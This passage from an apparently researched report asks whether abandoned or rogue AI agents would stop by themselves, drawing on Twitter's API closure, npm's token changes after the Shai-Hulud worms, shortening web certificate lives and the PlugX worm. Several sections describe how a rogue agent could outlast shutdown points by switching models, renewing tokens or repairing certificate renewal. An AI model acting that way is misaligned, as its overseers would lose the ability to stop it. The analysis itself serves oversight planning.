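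Researchers lost access too. *Social Bots* (2023), a review of methods for detecting automated accounts, reports that the change forced researchers to cancel or suspend many projects, including studies of spam and bots. Academics had been able to collect a million posts a month for free, but that now cost $5,000, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). Some researchers considered collecting posts from the website instead, but about half of the 167 in a survey described by Columbia Journalism Review worried about legal action. A European law now requires large platforms to share some data with researchers, but *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) found that most of the applicants it surveyed had been rejected or had received no answer.

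### Whether the spam bots left

Critics predicted that the closure would remove bots that followed the rules and leave the spam. Taraschuk told Hyperallergic he strongly doubted that scammers had been going through Twitter's checks on developers. A critic quoted in Nelson's *Twitter Implements API Paywall, but Will That Solve Its Enormous Bot Crisis?* thought the closure's real purpose was revenue.

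There are good reasons to expect this result. A platform can easily switch off a bot that uses its official API, because it knows which developer account is behind the bot. Spammers can avoid this by having software operate the ordinary website as a person would. The fee also matters less to someone who earns money from each account. If one $100 monthly subscription covered 100,000 spam accounts, each account would cost a tenth of a cent a month. Charging $100 per account would raise the spammer's bill to $10 million a month, but would also have cost Taraschuk about $50,000 a month for his art bots.

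The best measurement is from Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*. They looked for groups of accounts that behaved so similarly, for example by posting the same hashtags in the same order, that someone was probably coordinating them. These accounts posted about as often after Musk bought Twitter as before. The researchers also used a program to score how automated accounts appeared, and a random sample of 100 accounts from after the purchase scored higher than 100 from before it. The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers chose accounts in proportion to how much each one posted.

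However, the study compares the periods before and after the purchase in October 2022, not before and after the end of free access. Its data stop on 9 June 2023, so only about a third of the days in the later period fall after 4 April. If spam had halved in April, the later period's average would have fallen by only about 17%, a drop that could easily have gone undetected. Musk also dismissed much of the safety staff during these months, which may have let in more spam while the API changes kept some out.

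However, one preliminary draft, *Social media bots influence political news coverage* (Singh, 2024), suggests that at least some fake accounts did depend on the official interface (API). It found that members of the US Congress whose tweets attracted a high proportion of bot accounts lost followers after an earlier change to the API in November 2022.

Malicious bots remained after the closure. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) cites an analysis of a million posts about a Republican debate and an interview with Donald Trump in 2023. The analysis identified over 1,200 bot accounts spreading false stories. But one count cannot show whether there were fewer bots than before. Better measurements are unlikely because the closure cut off the data researchers used to find bots. Hickey and colleagues lost access partway through their study and had to use a smaller sample for 2023.

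The first half of the critics' claim is well supported, since named bots and services closed and their developers gave the new terms as the reason. The second half is plausible but weakly supported, because no study tracked spam accounts moving to another route, and those that survived may never have used the free API.

### Agents that adapt and agents that do not

Model retirement is the strongest support so far for the idea that an unsupervised agent stops by itself. An agent that can use only one named OpenAI or Anthropic model will lose that model within a year or two and cannot replace it. But the agent may not stay stopped, because its key and files usually remain, and anyone who changes the model's name can restart it. An agent built on the Assistants API is harder to revive.

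Many agents that do nothing to adapt will still outlast their models, because Google or a routing service will switch them to a replacement. The replacement is usually a newer model, so an agent may become more capable while nobody is watching, and its behaviour could change in ways its owner never tested. Redirection is convenient for paying customers, but it removes one of the few points at which an abandoned agent would otherwise stop.

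An agent that can edit its own settings and pay for a model loses very little when a company retires one. It usually has weeks or months of notice, and switching models may take a one-line change. A rogue agent would have a reason to prepare for the date, while an orphaned agent might not. Retirement may therefore stop mostly agents that cause little concern, much as critics expected Twitter's new prices to stop mostly harmless bots. But the spammers of 2023 were people who could open accounts, pay bills and rewrite their programs, and a rogue agent would have to do all of that itself.

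## How npm shortened its tokens after a self-replicating worm

In September 2025 a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through the software registry npm by stealing credentials. It automated part of what Twitter's spammers had done by hand, finding new access whenever it needed some. Over the next year npm made its credentials expire sooner and then, probably more importantly, made them harder to renew.

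npm is the main registry of JavaScript packages, which are bundles of code that other programmers can reuse. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs it. The people responsible for a package are its maintainers, and they upload new versions with a publishing token, a credential that npm accepts in place of a password.

Many maintainers store a token in a build service such as GitHub Actions and rarely upload anything by hand. The service runs a workflow (a script of build and release steps) every night or whenever the code changes. The workflow can keep releasing new versions long after its owner has stopped paying attention. If an AI agent is editing the code, the workflow publishes the agent's edits too.

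Until autumn 2025 these tokens could last indefinitely. The older "classic" tokens gave broad access to a maintainer's account. In 2022 GitHub added granular tokens, which maintainers could restrict to particular packages and set to expire on any date they chose. According to GitHub's *Limit scope of npm tokens with the new granular access tokens* (2022), the new tokens were meant for automation and did not require two-factor authentication, which asks a person for a second proof of identity, such as a passkey on their phone.

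### A worm that lived on stolen tokens

GitHub learned of the worm, known as Shai-Hulud, on 14 September 2025, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). The worm got into npm through hijacked maintainer accounts. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how it spread. The malicious code searched infected computers for credentials, used them to log in to npm as the developer, added itself to that developer's other packages and published them. It could then steal tokens from anyone who installed those packages.

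Each token only had to work long enough for the worm to publish the infected packages, which then spread without the token. Expiry would therefore have slowed the worm only when it found tokens that had already expired.

GitHub contained the outbreak by deleting the infected packages and blocking uploads that contained the worm's known code. CISA reported that more than 500 packages were compromised. *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), a notice published the same day by Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, gave a figure of over 180. It is unclear why the two figures differ.

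### From unlimited tokens to two-hour sessions

GitHub's first plan, from later that September, would have limited granular tokens to seven days. GitHub instead set a 90-day maximum for new tokens with permission to publish and cut their default lifetime from 30 days to seven, according to its *Strengthening npm security* (2025). The limit took effect on 13 October.

On 5 November GitHub extended the limit to existing tokens, so any due to expire after 3 February 2026 would instead expire on that day (GitHub's *npm security update*, 2025). New publishing tokens also required two-factor authentication by default. Automated workflows cannot complete that check, so maintainers could select a "Bypass 2FA" option for them.

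On 9 December GitHub revoked every classic npm token. It also began giving maintainers who log in from their own computers a two-hour session instead of a long-lived token, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

The changes in 2026 mostly affected tokens that skip the two-factor check. On 19 May, after another attack, GitHub revoked all such tokens that had publishing rights, and maintainers had to create new ones. On 31 July it stopped these tokens from creating other tokens. The last step, planned for around January 2027, will stop them from publishing packages directly. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that target, and GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) confirmed it on 18 September.

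### Tokens that created their own successors

Until 31 July 2026, a person who stole a token that skipped the two-factor check could use it to "mint new tokens", according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*. An intruder who stole a new 90-day token could therefore outlast the limit by creating a replacement just before each token expired. Five tokens in a row would cover more than a year.

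The intruder could have created a second token on the first day and kept their access even if the owner noticed the theft and revoked the stolen one. They could also have added their own account as a maintainer of the package, and then would not have needed the owner's tokens.

The limit therefore stopped only intruders and unattended software that failed to renew their tokens. A workflow that nobody had programmed to renew its token would stop publishing within 90 days, but an AI agent with the token and the ability to run commands might have worked out how to renew it.

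The July change kept the 90-day lifetime but required a two-factor check to renew a token, where previously holding the old token was enough. Any chain of tokens that an intruder had kept renewing the old way must have ended by 29 October 2026, 90 days after the last opportunity to extend it, though an intruder who had added their own account could still have access.

The gap existed partly because it was convenient. In 2022 GitHub had advertised that automated workflows could use granular tokens to manage an organisation's members. Maintainers also wanted easier renewal. Gooding (2025), in *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan*, quotes the developer Wesley Todd complaining that npm had no proper interface for creating tokens. In December GitHub added a command for creating them. If a program can get a new token using only its old one, easier renewal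 helps an intruder about as much as a maintainer.

Software can sometimes pass a two-factor check without a person present. In the discussion that Gooding describes, Samuel Attard, a maintainer of the desktop application toolkit Electron, said the project published more than 50 packages using time-based codes that a separate service passed to its workflows. Any program that has the secret behind such codes can generate them. GitHub no longer lets maintainers set up this kind of check and plans to phase out existing ones in favour of passkeys, which are harder to automate. Until it does, software may be able to pass the check alone on a few maintainers' accounts.

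### Trusted publishing and the abandoned workflow

GitHub would prefer maintainers to replace stored tokens with trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025. A maintainer specifies in the package's settings which code repository and workflow may publish it. Each time the workflow runs, the build service issues a short-lived, signed credential that identifies the run. npm accepts the upload if the credential matches the settings.

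This is much like the workload identity federation that Anthropic and OpenAI offer. It leaves no stored token for a worm to steal, but an orphaned workflow gets a new credential every time it runs.

The table below shows when an abandoned workflow would lose the ability to publish if it could not renew its own token.

| How the workflow publishes | When it stops publishing |
|---|---|
| Classic token | 9 December 2025 |
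| Granular token created before November 2025 | 3 February 2026 at the latest |
| Token that skips the two-factor check, created before 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 at the latest |
| The same kind of token, created since | Within 90 days |
| Trusted publishing, after one successful release | No fixed date |

A maintainer who follows GitHub's advice therefore removes the only part of the setup that would have expired. This makes the package harder to hijack, but if the maintainer then disappears, the workflow can keep releasing new versions until something else breaks.

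GitHub did add an expiry rule to trusted publishing in October 2026, to address a different problem. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm identified a trusted repository only by its name until the first release. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing, never used it and later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish malicious versions of the package.

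Under the new rule, the permission lapses 48 hours after a maintainer creates it unless the workflow publishes something in that time. After one successful release, the permission is tied to the repository's permanent identity and becomes "exempt from expiry". An orphaned workflow has usually published before, so the rule does not remove its access.

Such a workflow has fairly narrow permissions, though. Each permission covers one package, and changing who maintains the package takes a two-factor check. The workflow also cannot change which version npm recommends after a release unless the maintainer has turned on a setting that GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) introduced on 30 September. Before then, even maintainers who had moved to trusted publishing had to keep a token to change the recommended version. If one of them abandoned the package, the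 token would expire while the workflow kept publishing. The workflow could then release a faulty version but not point users back to the previous one.

For a rogue agent or an intruder, the workflow replaces the token as the target. Anyone who can change the workflow can make it publish something else, with a valid credential each time. This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a group of popular web development packages. VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) reports that attackers got into the project's legitimate release process and took a short-lived credential while a job was running. The short expiry did not protect the project because the attackers used the credential immediately.

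### Twenty-seven minutes in May 2026

The attack that led GitHub to revoke tokens on 19 May 2026 was part of the same campaign, which researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. The attackers took over an npm account named atool, which maintained 547 packages, many of them for drawing charts. Socket counted 639 malicious versions of 323 packages (*Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions*, 2026).

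Accounts differ on how long this took. Socket, a security company, reported an hour of activity, from about 01:56 to 02:56 UTC. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) described a 22-minute burst and reported slightly fewer malicious versions, 637 across 317 packages.

SafeDep's analysis is more useful here because it breaks the attack down by publication time. The attackers began with a few test uploads at 01:39, had published more than 300 versions by 01:56, and published about 314 more between 02:05 and 02:06. The attack lasted 27 minutes including the tests, and SafeDep's figure of 22 minutes seems to start at 01:44. *Reverse Shai-Hulud* (Pires, Zi and colleagues, 2026) also gives 01:39 to 02:06. Socket's start time matches the end of SafeDep's first wave, so its figure of an hour may reflect when its systems processed the packages, or it may include a few late uploads that SafeDep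 missed. Either way, the attackers published nearly all of the versions in less than half an hour.

Limiting a token's life to a number of days can do little against an attack this fast. A 90-day token lasts 4,800 times as long as the attack did, and even a two-hour login session would have been long enough to carry it out four times. A credential that expired at 01:57 would have halved the number of malicious versions but protected almost none of the packages, because the second wave mostly hit the same packages again. Socket's automatic detection took a median of 6.7 minutes per version, longer than the entire second wave.

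Jordan Harband, who maintains many npm packages, had made a similar objection in September 2025. According to Gooding, he doubted that shorter lifetimes would have prevented any real incident, because most involve either a maintainer who turns malicious or a token the attacker has just stolen. Mini Shai-Hulud is consistent with his view, since it came seven months after GitHub introduced the 90-day limit. But it does not show that the limit prevented nothing, since nobody counts the attacks that fail because a stolen token has expired.

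Expiry helps most with old tokens. GitGuardian found that 64% of the credentials it had confirmed as leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026. If they had all expired after 90 days and nobody could renew them, none would have worked after March 2023. Replying to npm (2025) on GitHub's forum, a maintainer who opposed the 90-day limit conceded that it could help in one case, when someone breaks into the build system of a package that has had no release for more than 90 days. The maintainer thought this too rare to justify the trouble, but it is the normal case for orphaned workflows.

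Revoking the tokens on 19 May was a blunter measure, but it worked at once. Attackers could no longer use any tokens of this kind, including stolen ones they had not yet used. The revocation also broke legitimate workflows until their maintainers created new tokens, and it must have stopped any orphaned workflow that still relied on a revoked token.

GitHub's longer-term answer to fast attacks is staged publishing. A workflow uploads a new version to a waiting area, and users cannot install it until a maintainer approves it with a two-factor check. An attacker with a stolen token could still upload malicious versions to the waiting area in 27 minutes, but they would infect nobody unless a maintainer approved one by mistake. An orphaned workflow would keep uploading new versions, but nobody would approve them. From January 2027, tokens that skip the two-factor check will only work for staged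 publishing, but workflows that use trusted publishing can still publish directly.

### What the changes cost maintainers

Maintainers complained about the changes at length on GitHub's forum, though many supported the aim. Attard welcomed the end of classic tokens and thought trusted publishing was the more secure future, but expected moving Electron's packages to be "quite annoying". Another maintainer, responsible for dozens of code repositories, said work on that scale takes months to plan, but GitHub had allowed only weeks.

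Some releases broke when the December changes took effect. One maintainer's release program checked a label to confirm that its token was suitable for automation, and GitHub had changed the label. Other people's workflows could no longer install private packages with read-only tokens, which were not supposed to be affected. A developer who only wanted to install packages objected to having to log in again every two hours.

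The most common complaint was about having to renew tokens. A token with the default seven-day life needs replacing 52 times a year, and one with a 90-day life four or five times. Some maintainers argued that frequent replacement would cause leaks, because each new token has to pass through someone's computer to reach the build service. Eric Cornelissen, who already used short-lived tokens, pointed out that npm had no way to recreate an expired token with the same settings. He expected many developers to save time by making tokens with far more access than necessary.

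Trusted publishing avoids this work, but maintainers initially had to set it up one package at a time. GitHub did not release a command to configure many packages together until February 2026, two months after it revoked the classic tokens (GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026)). Until September, each package could have only one trusted workflow. GitHub acknowledges in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that maintainers who released test versions from a second workflow had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token.

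Trusted publishing also worked with only two build services at first, GitHub Actions and GitLab. Companies that run their own build servers, for example with the popular program Jenkins, had to keep using tokens. One such user said that replacing tokens by hand every 90 days was not feasible and asked how they were supposed to get credentials. GitHub had added a third service, CircleCI, by July 2026, according to *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026).

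GitHub also moved its deadlines. It first planned to revoke classic tokens by mid-November 2025. It then told developers by email that it would do so in early November, and some maintainers received that email three days after the October limits had begun, according to heise's *After major attack*. GitHub later changed the date to 19 November, and finally to 9 December so that the new command for creating tokens would be ready. A second wave of Shai-Hulud struck in late November, while the classic tokens were still valid, and hit packages from companies such as Zapier and PostHog, according to BeyondMachines' *Massive npm supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages*. It is unclear whether keeping to the earlier date would have protected any of them.

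GitHub argues that long-lived tokens are one of the main ways attackers get into packages, and that shorter lifetimes reduce the damage a stolen token can do. It had intended to let maintainers adopt trusted publishing at their own pace, but wrote after the first worm that attackers "are not waiting". It acknowledged that the changes would cause friction, so it introduced them in stages. In its forum post, npm promised not to shorten token lifetimes further until better alternatives were available. GitHub has kept that promise, since the maximum is still 90 days, but the May revocation ended many tokens much sooner.

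The reply is reasonable about stolen tokens, but it does not solve the problem of unattended releases. Some projects publish a version every night, and one forum user warned that requiring a person to approve each one would make such projects impossible. These projects can use trusted publishing if their build service supports it. For everyone else, GitHub now offers tokens that can only submit versions for approval. A company with its own Jenkins server will therefore need a person to approve every release from January, and presumably a new token every 90 days.

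## Web certificates: short lives renewed by machines

GitHub made npm's tokens harder to renew without a person, but the organisations behind web certificates want software to do the renewing. They are cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47.

A web certificate is a file that links a site's domain name to a cryptographic key. An AI agent needs one only if other computers connect to it, for example because it runs a website or is started by a webhook. An agent that only sends requests, to its model or an email service, relies on those services' certificates.

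### What a certificate proves

A certificate proves a website's identity and sets up the encryption between the site and its visitors (Heaton, 2026, *The HTTPS padlock is about to need renewing eight times a year*). Organisations called certificate authorities issue them, and every browser and operating system has a list of the authorities it trusts.

The most common kind, a domain-validated certificate, proves only that whoever requested it controlled the domain at the time. The issuer does not have to check the requester's "real-world identity" (Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, 2019, *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*). Other kinds also confirm that a named organisation exists, but websites work without them.

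When a certificate expires, browsers show visitors a full-page warning that the connection is not secure. Visitors can often click past it, but most programs refuse to connect. A service that normally triggers an agent through its webhook would get an error instead. The agent would still have access to its model, so it might be able to fix the problem.

### From 398 days to 47

Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on the rules for certificates in the CA/Browser Forum. In April 2025 they adopted Apple's proposal to shorten certificates' lives in three steps. *Ballot SC081v3* (CA/Browser Forum, 2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. Ristić (2025) writes in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* that Apple forced the 398-day limit on reluctant issuers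 in 2020 but met little resistance this time.

The August 2026 text of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) still contains the schedule. Each limit applies only to new certificates, so a 398-day certificate issued just before the first change can last until April 2027.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates for free, has always used shorter lives than the rules require. It chose 90 days when it launched in 2015 because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) sets out the two steps by which it will move to 45 days.

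| Date of issue | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| From 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| From 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Let's Encrypt also offers "six-day" certificates, which last 160 hours. Customers have to ask for them, and the organisation has no plan to make them the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. Google's certificate service also has a six-day option (Helme, 2026, *Blink and you'll miss them*).

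The ballot gives several reasons for shorter lives. A certificate is accurate when issued but becomes less reliable over time. For example, someone who sells a domain may still hold a valid certificate and could use it to impersonate the new owner's site. Issuers also make mistakes, and a shorter life limits how long a faulty certificate stays in use. Shorter lives also let websites move sooner to a new type of encryption if researchers find a weakness in the old one.

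The most relevant reason here is that revocation works poorly. To cancel a certificate early, the issuer has to revoke it and publish the revocation, and each visitor's browser then has to check for it. Any of these steps can fail. Expiry needs only a browser with a working clock, and the ballot calls browsers' enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable". Expiry could likewise stop an unsupervised agent that nobody knew about, if it could not renew its credentials.

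### How a server renews its own certificate

Barnes and colleagues defined ACME, a protocol that lets a program on a server obtain certificates by itself. The process has five steps:

1. **Account key.** The program generates a pair of cryptographic keys and registers the public one with the issuer. It signs all its later messages with the private one. It can give a contact address but does not have to.
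2. **Order.** The program sends the issuer a list of the domain names it wants the certificate to cover.
3. **Challenge.** The issuer replies with tasks that only someone in control of the domain could do. One is to put a file with particular contents at a particular address on the website. Another is to add a line to the domain's DNS records, the public directory that tells computers where to find the site.
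4. **Proof of control.** The program does one of the tasks, and the issuer checks the result over the internet.
5. **Issue.** The program sends the public key for the new certificate. The issuer signs the certificate, and the program downloads and installs it.

To renew, the program repeats steps 2 to 5 with the same account key. The issuer tests only the server's control of the domain, so renewal doesn't require anyone to be responsible for the server. It works the same way if the owner has left the company, forgotten the server or died.

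The protocol allows two exceptions. An issuer that changes its terms of service can refuse further requests until someone agrees to the new ones, and the error message includes a web address for "a human user to visit". An issuer can also require each new ACME account to be linked to an existing customer account, which might depend on a contract or a payment. Neither is a strong barrier, because an agent with a browser could probably accept the new terms, and it could switch to an issuer that has no such requirement.

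Renewal can still fail for technical reasons. A program that proves control through DNS records usually needs an API key for the company that hosts them, and that key may expire or be revoked. According to SwissSign, a Swiss issuer, a CA/Browser Forum ballot adopted in October 2025 lets an owner avoid this dependency by setting up a DNS record once and reusing it for later renewals. Let's Encrypt planned to offer this method in 2026. It will help people who don't want to store a powerful DNS key on a web server, but it also means an abandoned server could renew its certificate without a working key.

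The renewal program can become outdated as well. Let's Encrypt switched off the first version of its ACME interface in June 2021, and servers whose software supported only that version could no longer renew. In July 2026 it stopped issuing certificates that a program can use to identify itself when it connects to other servers, as *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13* (2026) had announced. An agent that relied on such a certificate to log in to another server would have needed another method.

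The next change will affect programs that renew on a fixed timer. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) advises customers to search their scripts for numbers such as 60, 80 and 83, which are common renewal intervals in days. An abandoned server that renews every 80 days works today because its certificates last 90 days. Once they last 64 days, its site will go down for the last 16 days of each cycle and recover at the next renewal, so it will be available 80% of the time indefinitely. Programs that support a newer feature called ARI avoid this problem because they get the renewal time from the issuer.

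### The annual domain fee

A server that renews its own certificate can therefore keep operating as long as it controls its domain and its software works. Keeping a domain usually means paying a company called a registrar an annual fee, typically $10 to $20 for a .com address.

Suppose an owner registers a domain for one year on 1 January 2026, switches off automatic payment and never returns. The server renews its 90-day certificate about every 60 days, or six times that year. In January 2027 the registration lapses and the registrar stops directing visitors to the server. The next certificate renewal also fails, because the program can no longer prove that it controls the domain. With six-day certificates the server would renew about 80 times, but the site would still go down in January 2027.

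The domain fee is a better limit than the certificate because it requires money, but it is still a weak one. Owners can pay for up to ten years in advance. Many set up automatic card payments, which may continue until the card expires, and some card companies then send the new card's details to merchants. In a large company, one department may pay for hundreds of domains without knowing what each is for. If nobody pays, anyone can eventually register the domain and may then receive whatever the abandoned software sends there.

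An agent may also not need a paid domain. Many hosting companies give customers a free address under the company's own domain. Let's Encrypt now also issues six-day certificates for IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, and these certificates don't require a domain name. An agent using such a certificate would depend only on its server rental and its renewal program.

### What expired certificates have cost

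Expired certificates have repeatedly disabled systems that people were using and paying for. On 6 December 2018, about 32 million people in Britain lost mobile data because a certificate had expired in software that Ericsson supplied to the network operator O2. O2 fully restored its 4G service early the next morning. SoftBank, a Japanese operator with the same software, lost service for more than four hours.

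Browsers and operating systems store root certificates to recognise the issuers of other certificates. When Let's Encrypt was new, few devices had its own root, so it also relied on an older one from another issuer, IdenTrust. That root expired on 30 September 2021. Up-to-date browsers already had Let's Encrypt's newer root and were mostly unaffected, but some older software rejected valid websites, and customers of companies including Shopify and Fortinet reported problems.

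Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which play video and music from a phone, stopped working on 9 March 2025. A certificate that showed they were genuine Google devices had expired after ten years, so phones refused to connect to them. Google began sending out a fix about four days later, but owners who had reset their devices in the meantime had to wait longer.

The largest outage of 2026 suspected to involve an expired certificate hit Microsoft on 31 August. Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026) lists Exchange Online, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint among the affected services. Microsoft attributed the outage to an authentication setting. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reproduces an expired-certificate error that an IT consultant got that evening when trying to change a customer's account. An expired certificate would fit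 Microsoft's description, but the company did not confirm that one was the cause.

Sudden revocation can do similar damage. In October 2026 the issuer GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates, and browsers began to show warnings on government websites, according to Antipov's *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (2026). One affected company, Etail Solutions, told customers that nobody had stolen its certificate and that the revocation was "purely a compliance issue". It was still preparing a replacement when it posted the notice (Pingoru, *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked*, 2026). An abandoned server would have kept using the revoked certificate until its renewal program next replaced it, unless the program supported ARI and the issuer used ARI to request an early renewal.

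There is no reliable estimate of the total cost of certificate failures. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a figure from DigiCert, which sells certificates and tools for managing them and so has a commercial interest in a high number.

### Why devices without updates suffer most

A website's owner can replace an expired certificate in minutes, but a device's owner often can't, because the certificate is part of software that only the manufacturer can change. Google was still able to update its Chromecasts in 2025. If it had gone out of business or ended support, the devices would probably have stayed broken.

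Old devices also have old lists of roots. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, a root lasts between about eight and 25 years. A device that receives no updates will therefore gradually stop recognising websites as the roots on its list expire and sites move to newer ones. In late 2020, about a third of Android devices had software too old to include Let's Encrypt's own root. Let's Encrypt kept most of them working for another three years with a workaround that depended on Android ignoring the expiry dates of roots.

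This kind of expiry could eventually stop an AI agent that has no certificate of its own. If its operating system never updates, the agent may one day be unable to verify the server that hosts its model, and the connection will fail. An agent that can run commands could prevent this by updating its list of roots before the connection fails. Roots last so long that this would probably take many years, and most agents that use a commercial model would lose it to retirement well before then.

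### Whether shorter lives reduce outages

Supporters of shorter certificate lives argue that people forget a task they do once a year, but wouldn't tolerate doing it by hand eight times a year. Barnes and colleagues found in informal tests that website managers often needed one to three hours to obtain and install a certificate. At that rate, eight renewals a year would take eight to 24 hours per server. The University of Wisconsin–Madison already urges staff who renew by hand to switch to ACME, partly to prevent accidental expiry.

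The argument is plausible for ordinary websites. A program that renews certificates every month or so gets tested regularly, so a fault is likely to appear while the person who set it up still remembers how it works. The ballot, however, lists better automation only as a secondary benefit and adds that it is "not a panacea".

Automated renewal can also fail when a program fetches a new certificate but doesn't reload the web server, which may then keep using the old one. Let's Encrypt therefore recommends automating the reload and setting up alerts for failed renewals. The alerts matter more as certificate lives get shorter. If a program renews a certificate two thirds of the way through its life, there are 30 days left to repair a fault with a 90-day certificate, 15 days with a 45-day one, and about two days with a six-day one.

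A bigger weakness of the argument is that the new limits apply only to certificates that authenticate servers on the public internet, not to the ones behind the worst outages. The O2 and Chromecast failures involved certificates inside products, the 2021 failure involved a root certificate, and the Microsoft failure apparently involved an internal one. These cases do support the general point that long lives encourage neglect, since people may well forget about a ten-year certificate before it expires. But a manufacturer could safely use shorter-lived ones only if its devices reliably received updates.

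Heaton expects failures in systems whose certificates someone renews by hand, such as factory equipment, phone systems and connections between internal servers. Many of these systems have owners who rely on them, but some will be abandoned, and for those the new limits do work as a time limit. If an owner renews just before each expiry date and disappears at a random moment, the certificate has half its life left on average. That was about 199 days under the old maximum and will be about 24 days from 2029.

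Shorter certificate lives have a much smaller effect on an abandoned server with automatic renewal. If the renewal program breaks at a random moment, a 90-day certificate has about 60 days left on average, and a 45-day certificate about 30. Halving the life therefore takes the server offline about a month sooner, but only if renewal fails. A capable agent might notice the failure and repair it, so shorter lives will mostly remove neglected systems whose automation is missing or faulty.

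## The PlugX worm and other software that outlived its owners

Some malicious programs have kept running for years after their operators left. They run without any fee or access that must be renewed, whereas an abandoned website eventually loses its domain if nobody pays for it. These programs are the strongest evidence against the idea that unattended software stops by itself, though none of them used AI.

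### PlugX without its operators

PlugX gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer. It dates from 2008, and Chinese espionage groups have used it widely. In 2020 one of them, Mustang Panda, released a version that copies itself onto USB drives and infects the next computer on which someone opens the drive. It could therefore reach networks with no internet connection.

Each copy of the worm contacts a server at a fixed internet address for instructions. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos reports that the worm was still breaking out in new places in early 2023, including Ghana, Mongolia and Zimbabwe. By September 2023, the operators had given up the address. Sekoia, a French security company, suspects that the worm had spread to more computers than the operators could manage, according to SecurityWeek.

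Sekoia acquired the address for $7 and set up a sinkhole, a server that records which machines try to connect. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that it received about 1,000 requests per second. The company had expected a few thousand victims, but 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses contacted the server each day, and more than 2.5 million from over 170 countries did so over six months. About 15 countries, led by Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States, accounted for over 80% of one day's infections, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*.

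These figures count addresses because PlugX does not give each victim an identifier. Many internet providers regularly assign customers new addresses, so one computer can appear many times. Computers in an office can also share one address. The six-month total is probably much higher than the number of infected computers. If about 95,000 addresses appeared each day, the average address appeared on only seven days in six months, which suggests that many belonged to the same computers.

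For the same reason, Sekoia's estimate of 20,000 new infections a day is doubtful. At that rate, the worm would have added 100,000 victims every five days, about as many as contacted the server each day, yet the daily count stayed fairly stable. That count is the better guide to the number of infected computers, and it suggests very roughly 100,000.

### Deleting the worm through its own server

Buying the address also made a clean-up possible. PlugX runs commands sent by whoever controls the address, and one built-in command makes it delete itself. Sekoia also devised a way to clean any infected USB drive plugged in at the time, but this meant running new code on strangers' computers and moving their files. The company worried about the legal risks of a mass clean-up and left the decision to national authorities.

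Thirty-four countries asked for data on their infections, and ten went ahead with a clean-up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The Paris prosecutor's office and a French police unit supervised the operation, which mostly used the simpler self-delete command. The server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, about 11 per address. Some addresses probably covered several computers, and others may have belonged to a computer that an infected USB drive kept reinfecting.

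In the United States, the FBI needed a court's permission to delete PlugX from computers whose owners did not know it was there. According to the Justice Department, the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024 and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks before the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant says that at least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, and that numerous US computers were probably still infected in December 2024. By then, PlugX had run without its operators for at least 15 months, and possibly much longer, since it is unclear when they left.

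The reported results of the two operations add up to fewer than 10,000 addresses, computers and networks, about a tenth of what Sekoia saw on an ordinary day. Neither operation could reach computers without internet access or infected drives that nobody had plugged in. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way PlugX spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

### Conficker's slow decline

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, provides a much longer record. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses sinkhole records to track the infections until September 2014.

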